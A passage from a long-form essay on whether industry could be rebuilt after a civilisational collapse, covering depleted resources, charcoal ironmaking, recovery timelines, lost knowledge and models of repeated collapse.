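| Iron | 30% to 65% iron | Beams and rails, about 98% |
| Copper | About 0.6% copper | Wiring, over 99% |
| Aluminium | About 25% aluminium | Window frames and engine parts, over 90% |

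Copper ores are much poorer than they once were, but this would matter little at first because survivors with pliers could pull purer copper wiring out of walls. Miners in Cornwall in the early nineteenth century sold ore with around 8% copper. At today's 0.6%, a tonne of copper requires at least 170 tonnes of rock, and nearly all of it has to be crushed to powder.

Scrap aluminium would be valuable to people rebuilding industry. Extracting aluminium from ore takes a lot of electricity, and it was a precious metal until the 1880s, but scrap melts at 660 °C, which a charcoal fire can easily reach.

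A collapse would also leave a great deal of scrap. Rich countries have roughly ten tonnes of steel in use per person, which would be nearly 700 million tonnes in Britain. British ironworks made a little over two million tonnes in 1850, so Britain's steel would be about 300 years' supply at that rate.

*Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay about how each civilisation uses up resources that the next will need, argues that the metal left behind would be a small and short-lived supply. Its author expects much of it to corrode into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years. Recycling would lose some too. If people melted the metal down every ten years and lost 5% each time, half would be gone after about 130 years. More would be out of reach in sunken ships and buried suburbs.

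The objection is a good one for a collapse that lasts a thousand years, but it is weaker for iron than for other metals. Rust and iron ore are both made of iron oxide, and pure rust is more than 60% iron. Dartnell therefore treats a corroded skyscraper as a very rich ore. People would have to smelt it again, which takes more fuel than reheating sound steel, but only the rust that washes away is lost. The 500-year figure comes from Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us*, but the passage behind it describes aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans as still solid after five centuries. Much of the iron lost in recycling ends up in slag, the furnace waste, and people could recover some of it.

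Iron ore hasn't run out either. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, and western Australia has hills of ore that is around 60% iron. Copper is more likely to be a problem. Once the copper in old wiring had been used up, a society without big machinery would struggle to mine ore that is 0.6% copper, just as it needed the metal to build an electricity grid. Aluminium can replace copper in power lines, and already does in most long-distance ones, but it is a less convenient substitute in motors.

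### Phosphate

Plants need phosphorus, and no other element can replace it. Farmers now get most of their phosphorus from phosphate rock. Fields lose it when crops are harvested and when rain washes soil away, and much of it ends up in the sea, where nobody can collect it.

Rodriguez says that the phosphate supply will not seriously limit farming for several centuries, which fits the usual reserve figures. Known reserves are about 74 billion tonnes, and people mine roughly 240 million tonnes a year, so the reserves would last about 300 years even with eight billion people to feed. But about two-thirds of them are in Morocco and Western Sahara, and farmers in Canada or Siberia could get this phosphate only if ships were sailing again.

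Until then they could use manure, treated human waste and crushed bones. Bones work better after treatment with sulphuric acid, but most of the easily accessible volcanic sulphur has gone. This is one of the few cases where an exhausted deposit would cause trouble. Survivors could get sulphur for the acid by roasting pyrite, the common mineral known as fool's gold, but they would have to know some chemistry. Rodriguez thinks farms run this way could reach the level of the British agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could support five other people. If she is right, phosphate would limit the size of the population but would not stop some people from working in factories.

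### Dartnell's route without fossil fuels

In a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialise without coal or oil. He told 80,000 Hours that he left coal out deliberately because he was imagining a collapse one or two centuries from now, or survivors with no open-cast coal within walking distance. The essay therefore describes a worst case, not what people would face after a collapse in the 2040s. In the opening, which the blog Afflictor quotes, he writes that the most easily drained oil has already gone, and so has much of the shallowest coal, particularly in Britain.

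Mechanical power would be relatively easy to recover. Britain's first cotton factories ran on water wheels, and windmills have ground grain since the Middle Ages. A society that remembered how magnets and coils of wire produce a current could connect a generator to either. Dartnell pictures a medieval-looking windmill that makes electricity. During the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts.

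The amounts would be small at first. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so one such windmill could support roughly one person at today's European standard. Rivers offer much more energy. In the early twentieth century Norway, which had hardly any coal of its own, built fertiliser and aluminium plants beside its waterfalls, although it could buy machinery from countries that had plenty of coal.

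Dartnell doubts that people rebuilding industry could go straight to solar panels, because the panels need silicon almost as pure as the silicon in computer chips. Mirrors that focus sunlight to boil water for a steam turbine would be much easier to make.

Vehicles can run on wood gas instead of petrol. When wood smoulders in a closed container with too little air to burn fully, it gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which an ordinary petrol engine can burn after some changes. According to a manual from FEMA, the American government's emergency agency, wood gas powered 95% of tractors, lorries, fishing boats and similar machines in occupied Denmark during the Second World War, and 40% of motor traffic in Sweden. Drivers gave it up when oil returned, partly because the fumes are poisonous.

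*Wood gasification in catastrophes* reports a recent test in which a 2004 Ford Falcon drove a woodchipper and then a generator. The chips yielded 3.7 times as much energy as it took to make them, and the generator gave a steady 20 kilowatts, enough for about sixty British homes. If a fifth of the wood's energy became electricity, running the generator all year would take about 200 tonnes of wood, the yearly growth of some 20 hectares of woodland. Using that much wood would be well justified for a waterworks, but lighting a city this way would require a great deal of woodland.

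#### Heat for steel, cement and glass

Dartnell's route becomes difficult when people need heat instead of motion. Iron melts at 1,538 °C, and making cement and glass takes temperatures nearly as high. The excerpt in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) explains that solar mirrors are a poor source of this heat because they depend on the weather and it is hard to reach the temperature of a blast furnace with them. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* adds artificial fertiliser to the products that need a lot of heat.

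But wood fires can reach these temperatures. Charcoal, which is wood baked without air until mostly carbon is left, burns hotter than most coal, and people smelted iron with it for about three thousand years. English glassmakers heated their furnaces with wood until 1615, when the king banned the practice to save timber for the navy. The problem is producing enough heat, because there has to be enough wood and people have to cut and carry it.

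Charcoal also crumbles under the weight of ore in a very large furnace, while coke does not (Ackerman, 1990). A charcoal industry would therefore need many smaller furnaces spread through the forests. This would make iron more expensive, but Brazil, which has abundant wood and little good coal, has shown that charcoal ironmaking can work. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Sustainable charcoal* reported that 30% of the country's pig iron (the crude iron from a blast furnace) was made with charcoal.

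European history supports the same conclusion. A book review in La Vie des idées describes nineteenth-century efforts in France and Austria to run the iron and steel industry on wood. Coal replaced wood in the second half of the century because transport became cheaper and governments freed trade. Survivors with no cheap coal to import wouldn't face competition from it.

Electricity could replace some of the fuel used to make steel. An electric arc furnace needs about 500 kilowatt-hours to melt a tonne of scrap, so a 10-megawatt hydroelectric plant running at half its capacity could supply enough power to melt nearly 90,000 tonnes a year. Steelmakers were using such furnaces by 1910. Survivors with hydropower and scrap from ruins could therefore make a fair amount of steel without cutting down forests for fuel, until the scrap ran out.

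### How much woodland iron would need

The area of woodland that supplies an ironworks indefinitely, without shrinking the forest, is

$$\text{area}=\frac{M\times k\times w}{y}$$

Here *M* is the tonnes of iron made per year, *k* the tonnes of charcoal needed per tonne of iron, *w* the tonnes of wood needed per tonne of charcoal, and *y* the tonnes of wood a hectare grows per year. Dartnell puts the annual yield of broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's at 4 to 5 tonnes an acre, which makes *y* about 10 to 12.

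Britain made about a million tonnes of iron a year in the mid-1830s, as it began to build railways. With a decent furnace, *k* might be 1, so making that much with charcoal would take a million tonnes of it. If *w* is 5, that charcoal would take five million tonnes of wood. At 10 tonnes a hectare, the wood would come from 500,000 hectares, or 5,000 square kilometres, about a quarter of Wales. The area needed depends heavily on skill, and the table gives rough values for worse and better methods.

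| Methods | *k* | *w* | *y* | Woodland for a million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude kilns and furnaces, slow-growing trees | 2 | 6 | 5 | 24,000 km², more than all of Wales |
| Decent kilns and furnaces, managed woodland | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5,000 km² |
| Good kilns and furnaces, fast-growing plantations | 0.75 | 4 | 20 | 1,500 km², slightly less than Greater London |

Foresters in the early modern period knew how to get a steady supply of wood by coppicing, or cutting trees such as ash or willow to a stump and letting them grow back for 5 to 15 years. A Britain with a tenth of its present population could easily spare the amount of land shown in the middle row. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that forest would return to abandoned farmland by itself within a decade or two.

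Coal had other uses besides making iron, though. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice provides as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. At that rate, replacing the roughly 50 million tonnes that Britain mined in 1850 would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the island. Replacing the 290 million tonnes mined in 1913 would have taken more land than Great Britain has.

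Wood could therefore support the start of an industrial economy, but not one as large as Britain's. As the population recovered, people would want to grow food on the land that supplied the wood. Britain faced this conflict in the sixteenth century and turned to coal. A society without coal would have to turn to rivers, wind and eventually nuclear power before the price of wood stopped its growth. Dartnell thinks parts of Scandinavia or Canada, with fast rivers and large forests, would have the best chance.

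He concludes that industrialising without coal, the worst case, would be very difficult at best and might not be possible. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), a blog post that reprints the end of his essay, makes a stronger claim in its headline.

One of Dartnell's reasons for doubt seems weaker for survivors than for a society that had never industrialised. He asks whether anyone without cheap coal could have afforded to experiment with early steam engines. The first ones turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into work, and mostly pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. But survivors who knew how a good engine works would not need to build the inefficient ones first. This assumes that the knowledge survives, which Dartnell also assumes for turbines and engines.

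### Leaving coal in the ground as insurance

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that survivors' need for fossil fuels is one more reason to stop burning them soon. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes his estimate that, with today's natural resources, the chance of recovering from the kind of catastrophe he has in mind is at least 95%. He puts it below 90% if people had already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. On his figures, losing those fuels could roughly double the chance that recovery fails.

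The benefit before 2050 is small. Assuming slow AI progress and the lower risk of collapse, the chance of a collapse before machine intelligence is 2.7%. Lowering the probability of recovery by five percentage points would then add only about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of foreclosure. Even that is an overestimate, because most of the coal will still be there in 2050. The benefit is mainly for people who might face a collapse in 2150, if nobody has built machine intelligence by then.

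Climate policy could provide most of this insurance without anyone intending it. Welsby, Price and Pye (2021), in *Climate change*, estimate that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would mean leaving 90% of the world's coal unused. Burning less would also leave survivors a milder climate to farm in, which may matter more than the fuel. *Climate change and longtermism* puts the most likely warming at 7 °C if people burned all the recoverable fossil fuels.

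When demand for coal falls, expensive deep mines tend to close first and cheap surface mines last, which would leave survivors of a collapse with less of the shallow coal they could dig most easily. A policy meant as insurance would protect some thick, shallow seams near rivers and good farmland, even if it let companies keep mining deeper coal elsewhere. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes something like this, with the federal government keeping coal as it already keeps oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Current American rules discourage this, since a company that leases federal land for coal and doesn't mine it can lose the lease.

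### Whether scarcity would block a second attempt

After a collapse in the next few decades, scarce fuel and ore would probably slow industrialisation rather than block it. In some places, shallow coal alone would be enough to repeat the industrialisation of the nineteenth century, and survivors would have better metal than the Victorians did. Rodriguez guesses that depleted resources and leftover goods together would multiply the speed of recovery by between 0.5 and 1.5, and leans towards a faster recovery. Her upper figure looks optimistic for places that would have to carry coal across a continent without railways, but even at the lower figure, recovery would only take twice as long.

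Several shortages would have to occur together to stop people from rebuilding industry. This is most plausible if the collapse comes after people have burned the shallow coal, and lasts long enough for scrap metal to scatter and for everyone to forget how to generate electricity. Each of these problems makes the others worse. Without scrap, people need more charcoal to smelt ore, and without electricity they have no way to burn less wood.

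Hoyle's claim about other species is harder to defend than his claim about us. Much of Wyoming's coal formed about 60 million years ago, after the dinosaurs had died out. If another intelligent species took a hundred million years to evolve, new coal could have formed by then, and erosion and mountain-building could have brought deep seams to the surface. Nobody knows whether other planets have coal, so intelligent life there might have many chances to build industry, or none.

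## How long recovery would take, and what repeated collapses would do

If scarce fuel and ore would only slow survivors down, the time they need to recover depends mostly on how severe the collapse is and how much knowledge they lose. Few people have studied this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and governments have little reason to plan for a world in which their own country has probably disappeared. Rodriguez's two essays are still the fullest attempt. One is about whether the survivors of a collapse would die out, and the other, the draft she now considers outdated, is about whether their descendants would rebuild industry.

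### How many people would have to survive

Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could restart the species at 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex. A smaller group might still survive. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have high rates of several inherited diseases.

Most catastrophes would leave far more people than that. Between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on, there would still be at least 50 million farmers. Others could live on leftover food while they learned to grow their own, during what Dartnell calls a grace period. Rodriguez estimates that the leftovers would feed billions of people for a year at most, but might feed a much smaller number for a decade. She expects many people to be killed over these supplies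 until few enough are left to live on them.

She also asks how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose only one person in a thousand survives, leaving 8 million people, and each group of survivors has a 99% chance of dying out. With *n* independent groups, the chance that they all die out is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
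|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows depend on the assumption that a group as large as a city would almost certainly lose every member, which is hard to believe. The assumption that the groups' fates are independent is weaker still, as she acknowledges. If there were a 10% chance of a disease or a winter that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were.

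Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.999% of humanity to leave so few people, so for most collapses the recovery probability *r* depends on what the survivors' descendants manage to rebuild.

### Going back to farming

Rodriguez assumes a collapse so deep that people have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She still expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it. After the last ice age ended 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently, within about 5,000 years of each other. This suggests that farming depends more on a stable climate than on a rare insight. Survivors would also have seeds and know that planting them works.

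She has become more pessimistic since she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme warming could take that stable climate away. Temperatures would then stay high for hundreds of thousands of years, and farming might be much harder than it was for the first farmers. The IPCC expects far less warming than that by 2050, so the worry applies mainly to a later collapse.

The archaeological and historical record gives rough times for each stage of the climb.

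| Stage | Typical time in the past | What would be different for survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to settled farming | 2,000 years | They would have seeds and know the idea |
| Early farming to large, complex states | 2,500 years | They might have books and a common script |
| Complex states to industry | 500 years | They would have examples, but perhaps nobody to buy machines from |

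The evidence for the first stage is that farming in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from early attempts to an established way of life. Radiocarbon dates show that most prehistoric populations recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years, and that the longest decline lasted about 2,000 years. But a population can return to its old size without learning anything new, so these recovery times are only loosely related to how long it takes to invent farming.

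The figure for the second stage is better supported, because regions that had little or no contact with each other, such as China, Egypt and the Andes, went through it at a similar pace. The figure for the third stage comes from the share of people who work on farms, which began to fall in parts of Europe around 1500. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in fifty years, but it could import machines and methods from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors could do the same only if some country, perhaps Australia, had kept its industry.

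The three stages add up to about 5,000 years, but that counts only the time successful societies took once they had started. Modern humans had lived for at least 200,000 years before anyone began the first stage.

### The industrial revolution happened only once

Every industrial country today either took part in or copied a single industrial revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. This is the weakest evidence in the argument for recovery, because we can infer very little from one case about how often to expect another.

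Historians disagree about how close other societies came to industrialising. Rome had growing coal production, long-distance trade and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and the number of registered households nearly tripled in 120 years. If a large market is enough for industry, Rome and China may have been unlucky not to industrialise. Other historians think Britain may have been very lucky, because industry needed a combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of experiment.

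Farming began independently several times and industry only once, but this is almost no evidence about whether industry is less likely to arise. Rodriguez points out that traders and travellers were already carrying ideas around the world by 1760. Once Britain had industrialised, others could copy it before they had time to industrialise independently.

She treats the wait as random, with the same chance of an industrial revolution in every year after farming begins. If *m* is the average wait, the chance that one happens within *t* years is

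$$1-e^{-t/m}$$

Her best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. She intends this to mean that half of all re-run histories would have industrialised by now, although that would strictly make the average about 14,000. In her pessimistic case, only a tenth would have done so, which makes *m* about 90,000 years. The actual date of Britain's industrial revolution, some 10,000 years after farming began, is less than four times as likely with the shorter average as with the longer one, so it gives someone who already believed in the longer wait little reason to change their mind.

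#### How much faster a second attempt might be

Survivors would not start from nothing, so Rodriguez divides these waits by a series of guesses about how much faster or slower recovery would be.

| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
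| Distrust of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

Dividing by the figures in the last row reduces 10,000 years to 100–3,700, and 90,000 years to 1,000–33,000. Most of the reduction comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and she calls her figure for their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the best-guess wait would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Religions and legal ideas have lasted for millennia, but western Europe kept its church and much of its Roman law after the empire fell and still took thirteen centuries to reach the steam engine.

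To turn waiting times into a recovery probability, she asks whether industry or natural extinction would come first. This is the same kind of race as the one between collapse and the transition. If *E* is the average time before some natural disaster kills everyone, then

$$r=\frac{E}{E+m}$$

where *m* is now the shortened wait. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that *E* is at least 870,000 years, which gives an *r* of 97% to 99.99%. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone rules out only values below about 14,000 years, and with *E* that low, *r* could be anywhere from 32% to 99%. The lower figures are very pessimistic, since they assume the highest rate of natural extinction that our species' survival allows.

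But the calculation leaves out the possibility that people survive and never industrialise. It uses the same chance of industrialising for every century, so survivors are bound to succeed if they last long enough. If there were a 10% chance of a permanent obstacle, such as a ruined climate, *r* could not be higher than 90% however long people survived. MacAskill's estimate of at least 95% is lower than most of Rodriguez's figures and seems easier to defend.

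Survivors might choose not to rebuild industry, especially if technology had caused the disaster. Rodriguez doubts that this would last. Every group in the world would have to refuse for thousands of years, even though any group that rebuilt industry would be richer and better armed than its neighbours.

### What people would forget

The survivors' children would never have seen a power station working, and small societies can lose skills they badly need. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific once forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and were stuck there for generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains such losses by the fact that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few turn out better and others can learn from them, but a small population may have no such pupils, so the skill fades.

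A surviving example does not always help people recover a technology. Europeans largely stopped building in concrete after Rome fell and did not fully take it up again until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon, with its concrete dome, was still standing in Rome.

Books are the best reason to expect less forgetting this time. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 700,000 of them in countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. Damp and insects would destroy many of the books within decades. But paper can last for centuries in a desert, and about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

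Governments and universities could improve these odds cheaply. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, who had watched the first nuclear test, asked his chief librarian how to preserve a record of civilisation. The librarian drew up a plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes and bury copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because they thought libraries in small university towns would survive anyway.

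A book can explain germs or crop rotation well enough for someone to act on it, but it is much less useful for surgery or glass-blowing, which depend on manual skill. If a collapse lasted longer than a human life, nobody would be left to demonstrate these skills. People five centuries later might also struggle with the book's language, and they would need someone to teach them to read.

### From steam engines to computer chips

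Regaining industry would not be enough to build machine intelligence. Britain had cotton mills in the 1770s, but nobody made a transistor, the tiny switch that computers are built from, until 1947. Getting from the transistor to ChatGPT took another 75 years and a world market of billions of people.

Purity is one difficulty. Heating quartz with charcoal in an electric furnace produces silicon that is 98% or 99% pure, but chips need silicon with fewer than one foreign atom in a billion. Chip makers turn the silicon into a gas, distil it repeatedly, turn it back into a solid and grow it into a single crystal. Each step needs other very pure chemicals, so a chip industry requires a large chemical industry first.

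Precise tools take a long time to develop because people need good tools to make better ones. According to Rodriguez, the first precise metal screw thread took two or three hundred years of gradual improvement. Survivors could save most of that time by taking a good screw from an abandoned lathe. They could not do the same with the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each contains about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers.

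Chip factories also need steady power. In 2019 a 13-minute power cut at a memory-chip plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for weeks. A society that ran on windmills and small rivers would need large power reserves before it could operate a plant like that.

The size of the market may be the hardest limit for a small population. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion. That is $20 per customer if a billion people buy its chips, but $2,000 if only ten million do, not counting design or materials. Weak demand could also stop progress without a disaster. In a scenario Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers can't make good use of faster chips, so demand falls and manufacturers stop improving them.

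Survivors could start with much simpler chips. In 2021 an American student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, although he used second-hand equipment and bought his silicon wafers ready-made. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and a leading AI chip in 2024 had 208 billion, which is about 26 doublings, or roughly one every two years. People who knew which designs had worked could skip the failures, but they would still have to build each generation of tools with the previous one. Once they had regained the industry of the 1950s, a population of a hundred million would probably still need at least several decades to do this, and might need centuries.

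#### Could old computers and AI models help?

A collapse would leave billions of computers behind, but most would not work for long. Hard disks often fail within ten years of regular use. Flash memory, which phones and most laptops use, can lose its contents after a few years without power. Chips might last for decades in a dry place, but other parts would fail sooner, such as the capacitors in power supplies, which dry out. If a tenth of the remaining AI chips failed every year, half would have failed within seven years.

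An AI model is easier to save than the hardware it runs on. It is a file of numbers, and companies publish some models for anyone to download, so copies exist in many countries. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on one hard disk. Running it takes a rack of specialised chips, but smaller models run on a laptop that a solar panel could charge. In the first ten or twenty years after a collapse, when survivors would most need to learn about wells, seeds and infections, such a model could be very useful for teaching them, provided they checked its answers for mistakes.

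After that, someone would have to keep copying the file to fresh disks until people could make computers again. Printing it would be impractical, because at one byte to a character and a million characters to a book, a trillion parameters would fill a million books. Film is more practical. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored copies of public computer code in an Arctic mine, on film designed to last a thousand years. A model stored this way would be useless to a society with steam engines. But a society that had just rebuilt modern chips could use it to skip decades of research into how to program them, so saved models might greatly shorten the last stage of recovery.

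### Vinge's Wheel of Time

People who recover from one collapse could suffer another. In his 2007 talk on futures without a Singularity, Vinge described a possibility he called the Wheel of Time, a series of disasters and recoveries that goes on for tens of thousands of years. The other two possibilities he sketched were a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which ends very badly, and a long golden age in which population gently declines and everyone becomes well off.

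Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, because the Earth is not stable, technology can be terribly destructive, and even the best planning will fail over a long enough period. He wrote that "we know almost nothing" about how far population and technology would fall in each cycle or how long a cycle would last, except that the worst disasters could probably kill everyone. In his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, the people who stay important through all the cycles are archaeologists and those who search old software for something useful.

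Vinge's remedy was to settle other parts of the solar system. Humanity has only one civilisation to learn from, and can't safely test which disasters it would survive. Independent settlements could learn from each other's failures, and one could survive if another fell. He admitted that cheap access to space would also give more people the means to attack each other.

### The chance that nobody ever gets there

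If survivors can try again, a single collapse matters less, but each new civilisation might also collapse. Let *s* be the chance that a civilisation reaches the transition to machine intelligence before it collapses, and let *F* be the chance of foreclosure. Suppose for now that *s* and *r* are the same every time.

The present civilisation collapses first with probability 1 − *s*. The survivors then fail to recover with probability 1 − *r*, and the chance of the transition is gone for good. If they do recover, they are in the same position as people today, so their chance of foreclosure is *F* again:

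$$F=(1-s)\big[(1-r)+rF\big]$$

Solving for *F* gives

$$F=\frac{(1-s)(1-r)}{1-(1-s)r}$$

| Chance of reaching the transition, *s* | *r* = 0.99 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 19% | 54% |

The first two values of *s* come from letting the race between collapse and the transition continue until one of them happens, instead of stopping in 2050. If the yearly chance of the transition is 2.1%, *s* is about 0.94 when the yearly risk of collapse is 0.14%, and about 0.7 when it is 1%. The third value is for someone who thinks machine intelligence is very hard to build or civilisation is very fragile.

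Later collapses add little when *s* is high. At *s* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.9, the first collapse alone accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points of risk, because most civilisations that recover then succeed. The value of *r* matters much more, since lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies the risk by nearly ten. The evidence about recovery is not good enough to tell which value is closer to the truth.

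Like the three-part argument, the formula leaves out survivors who regain industry but never build advanced computers.

### When each attempt is harder than the last

The assumption that *r* and *s* stay constant is convenient but doubtful, since every civilisation uses up some of the resources the next one needs. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to recover once or even a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to recover many times.

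Suppose that *r* is 0.9 after the first collapse, 0.7 after the second, and falls by 0.2 each time until it reaches zero. At *s* = 0.7, the chance of foreclosure rises from 4% to 6.5%. At *s* = 0.3 it doubles, from 19% to 38%. Falling odds of recovery therefore matter mainly to people who expect several collapses before anyone succeeds.

A rebuilt civilisation might also be less likely to succeed once it has recovered. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* focuses on this possibility, though it defines success as spreading to other stars, not building machine intelligence. It treats a civilisation as in danger from the time it can destroy itself until it has spread widely enough to be safe. If this period lasts *N* years and the yearly risk of collapse is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through it is again $(1-h)^N$.

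Scarcer resources slow progress, so *N* is larger for each new civilisation. In one of the essay's middle cases, the danger lasts 155 years, 80 of which have passed since 1945, and the yearly risk is 0.3%.

| Civilisation | Years of danger to get through | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The present one | 75 | 80% |
| The next, if progress is as fast as before | 155 | 63% |
| The next, if progress takes 1.4 times as long | 219 | 52% |
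| The next, if it takes 4 times as long | 620 | 16% |
| The next, if it takes 16 times as long | 2,480 | 0.06% |

The second row is not in the essay, but it follows from the same formula. More than half of the fall from 80% to 52% occurs because the next civilisation would have to start again from its own equivalent of 1945, while the present one has already survived 80 dangerous years. This part of the fall does not depend on resources.

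*Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares resources to apples on a very tall tree whose low branches are already bare. A reader objected that this image fits recovery better than later success, because bare branches make it harder to rebuild tall ladders, but people who have rebuilt them can reach the high apples as before. That seems right, but slow progress could still be dangerous. If a second civilisation took twice as long to get from nuclear weapons to machine intelligence, with a collapse risk of 1% a year, its *s* would fall from about 68% to 51%.

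It is much harder to say whether progress would be slower. According to the essay, leftover metal would probably give little lasting help, but the essay has less on leftover knowledge, which doesn't run out with use. People who had read about the last nuclear war might be more careful with nuclear weapons, or might build them sooner because they knew such weapons would work.

*two tools for rethinking existential risk* provides two calculators that let readers enter their own estimates. The simple one uses a cyclical model, in which the odds of moving between stages, such as preindustrial and industrial, are the same in every rebuilt civilisation. The full one uses a decay model, in which the odds can get worse with each collapse, and needs around 65 inputs, which the post openly describes as guesses. In one example, the simple calculator gives the following chances of eventually spreading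 to other stars.

| Starting point | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Today | 52% |
| A rebuilt civilisation that can again destroy itself | 28% |
| A rebuilt industrial society | 27% |
| A preindustrial society after a collapse | 23% |

On these guesses, a fall to preindustrial life is a little more than half as bad as extinction, since it removes 29 of the 52 percentage points. Failure to rebuild is a small part of the loss, because the preindustrial society has about an 82% chance (23 divided by 28) of getting back to a level at which it could destroy itself. Most of the loss comes from the assumption that a second attempt at getting through the dangerous period would be much less likely to succeed than ours.

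### A simulation of the next thousand years

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, the astrobiologists Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated collapse and recovery to estimate for how much of its history a civilisation might be visible to distant astronomers. They simulated ten imagined futures for humanity, from authoritarian rule to peaceful life alongside machines, 200 times each, with each run covering a thousand years.

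In their model, a civilisation has a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a set number of years, after which a set fraction of the original stock reappears and growth resumes. These are five of the ten futures:

| Future | Starting stock | Used per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Share of time active |
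|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 0 | 91% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | 38% |

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. When Blanco and colleagues varied one input at a time, the rate of resource use and the fraction of the resource stock that comes back usually made the most difference. The exception was Sword of Damocles, a high-technology future with a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, where that chance mattered most. They conclude that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing the risk of disasters.

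That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers they chose, which they say are "not based on empirical observation". The Golden Age never collapses because they assume it uses no resources and has no disasters. Deus Ex Machina first collapses after 689 years on average, close to the 692 years its stock of resources would last at its yearly rate of use.

In Living with the Land, the initial stock lasts 240 years. Each collapse is followed by 100 dormant years, then a recovery with a tenth of that stock, which lasts 24 years. Six of these 124-year cycles fit into the remaining 760 years of the 1,000-year period, so the total active time is 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38%.

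Technology grows and shrinks in the model but makes almost no difference, because it does not affect how fast a civilisation uses resources, how likely a disaster is or how long recovery takes. A society that forgets 80% of what it knows therefore takes as long to recover as one that forgets nothing. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that better technology could open up new resources and suggest adding this to later versions.

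The simulation also can't help estimate *r*, because every collapsed civilisation recovers after a fixed delay, usually 40 to 100 years. That is shorter than the low end of Rodriguez's range for people who have to start again from farming. Such delays might suit a milder collapse in which engineers and libraries survive, but Blanco and colleagues chose them to fit each story about government and society, not from evidence about how quickly people could rebuild.

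## Whether foreclosure would be a catastrophe and a reason to hurry

An unrecoverable collapse could leave millions of people farming and raising families for hundreds of thousands of years. The deaths in the collapse would be terrible by almost anyone's values. Whether losing the technology would be a further catastrophe depends mostly on how much weight we give to the people who would have lived because of that technology.

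### Why Bostrom thinks it would be

Bostrom's reason, given in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is the size of the future an advanced civilisation could have. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If minds could run on computers, each star could power about 10²⁵ of them, for a total of 10³⁸.

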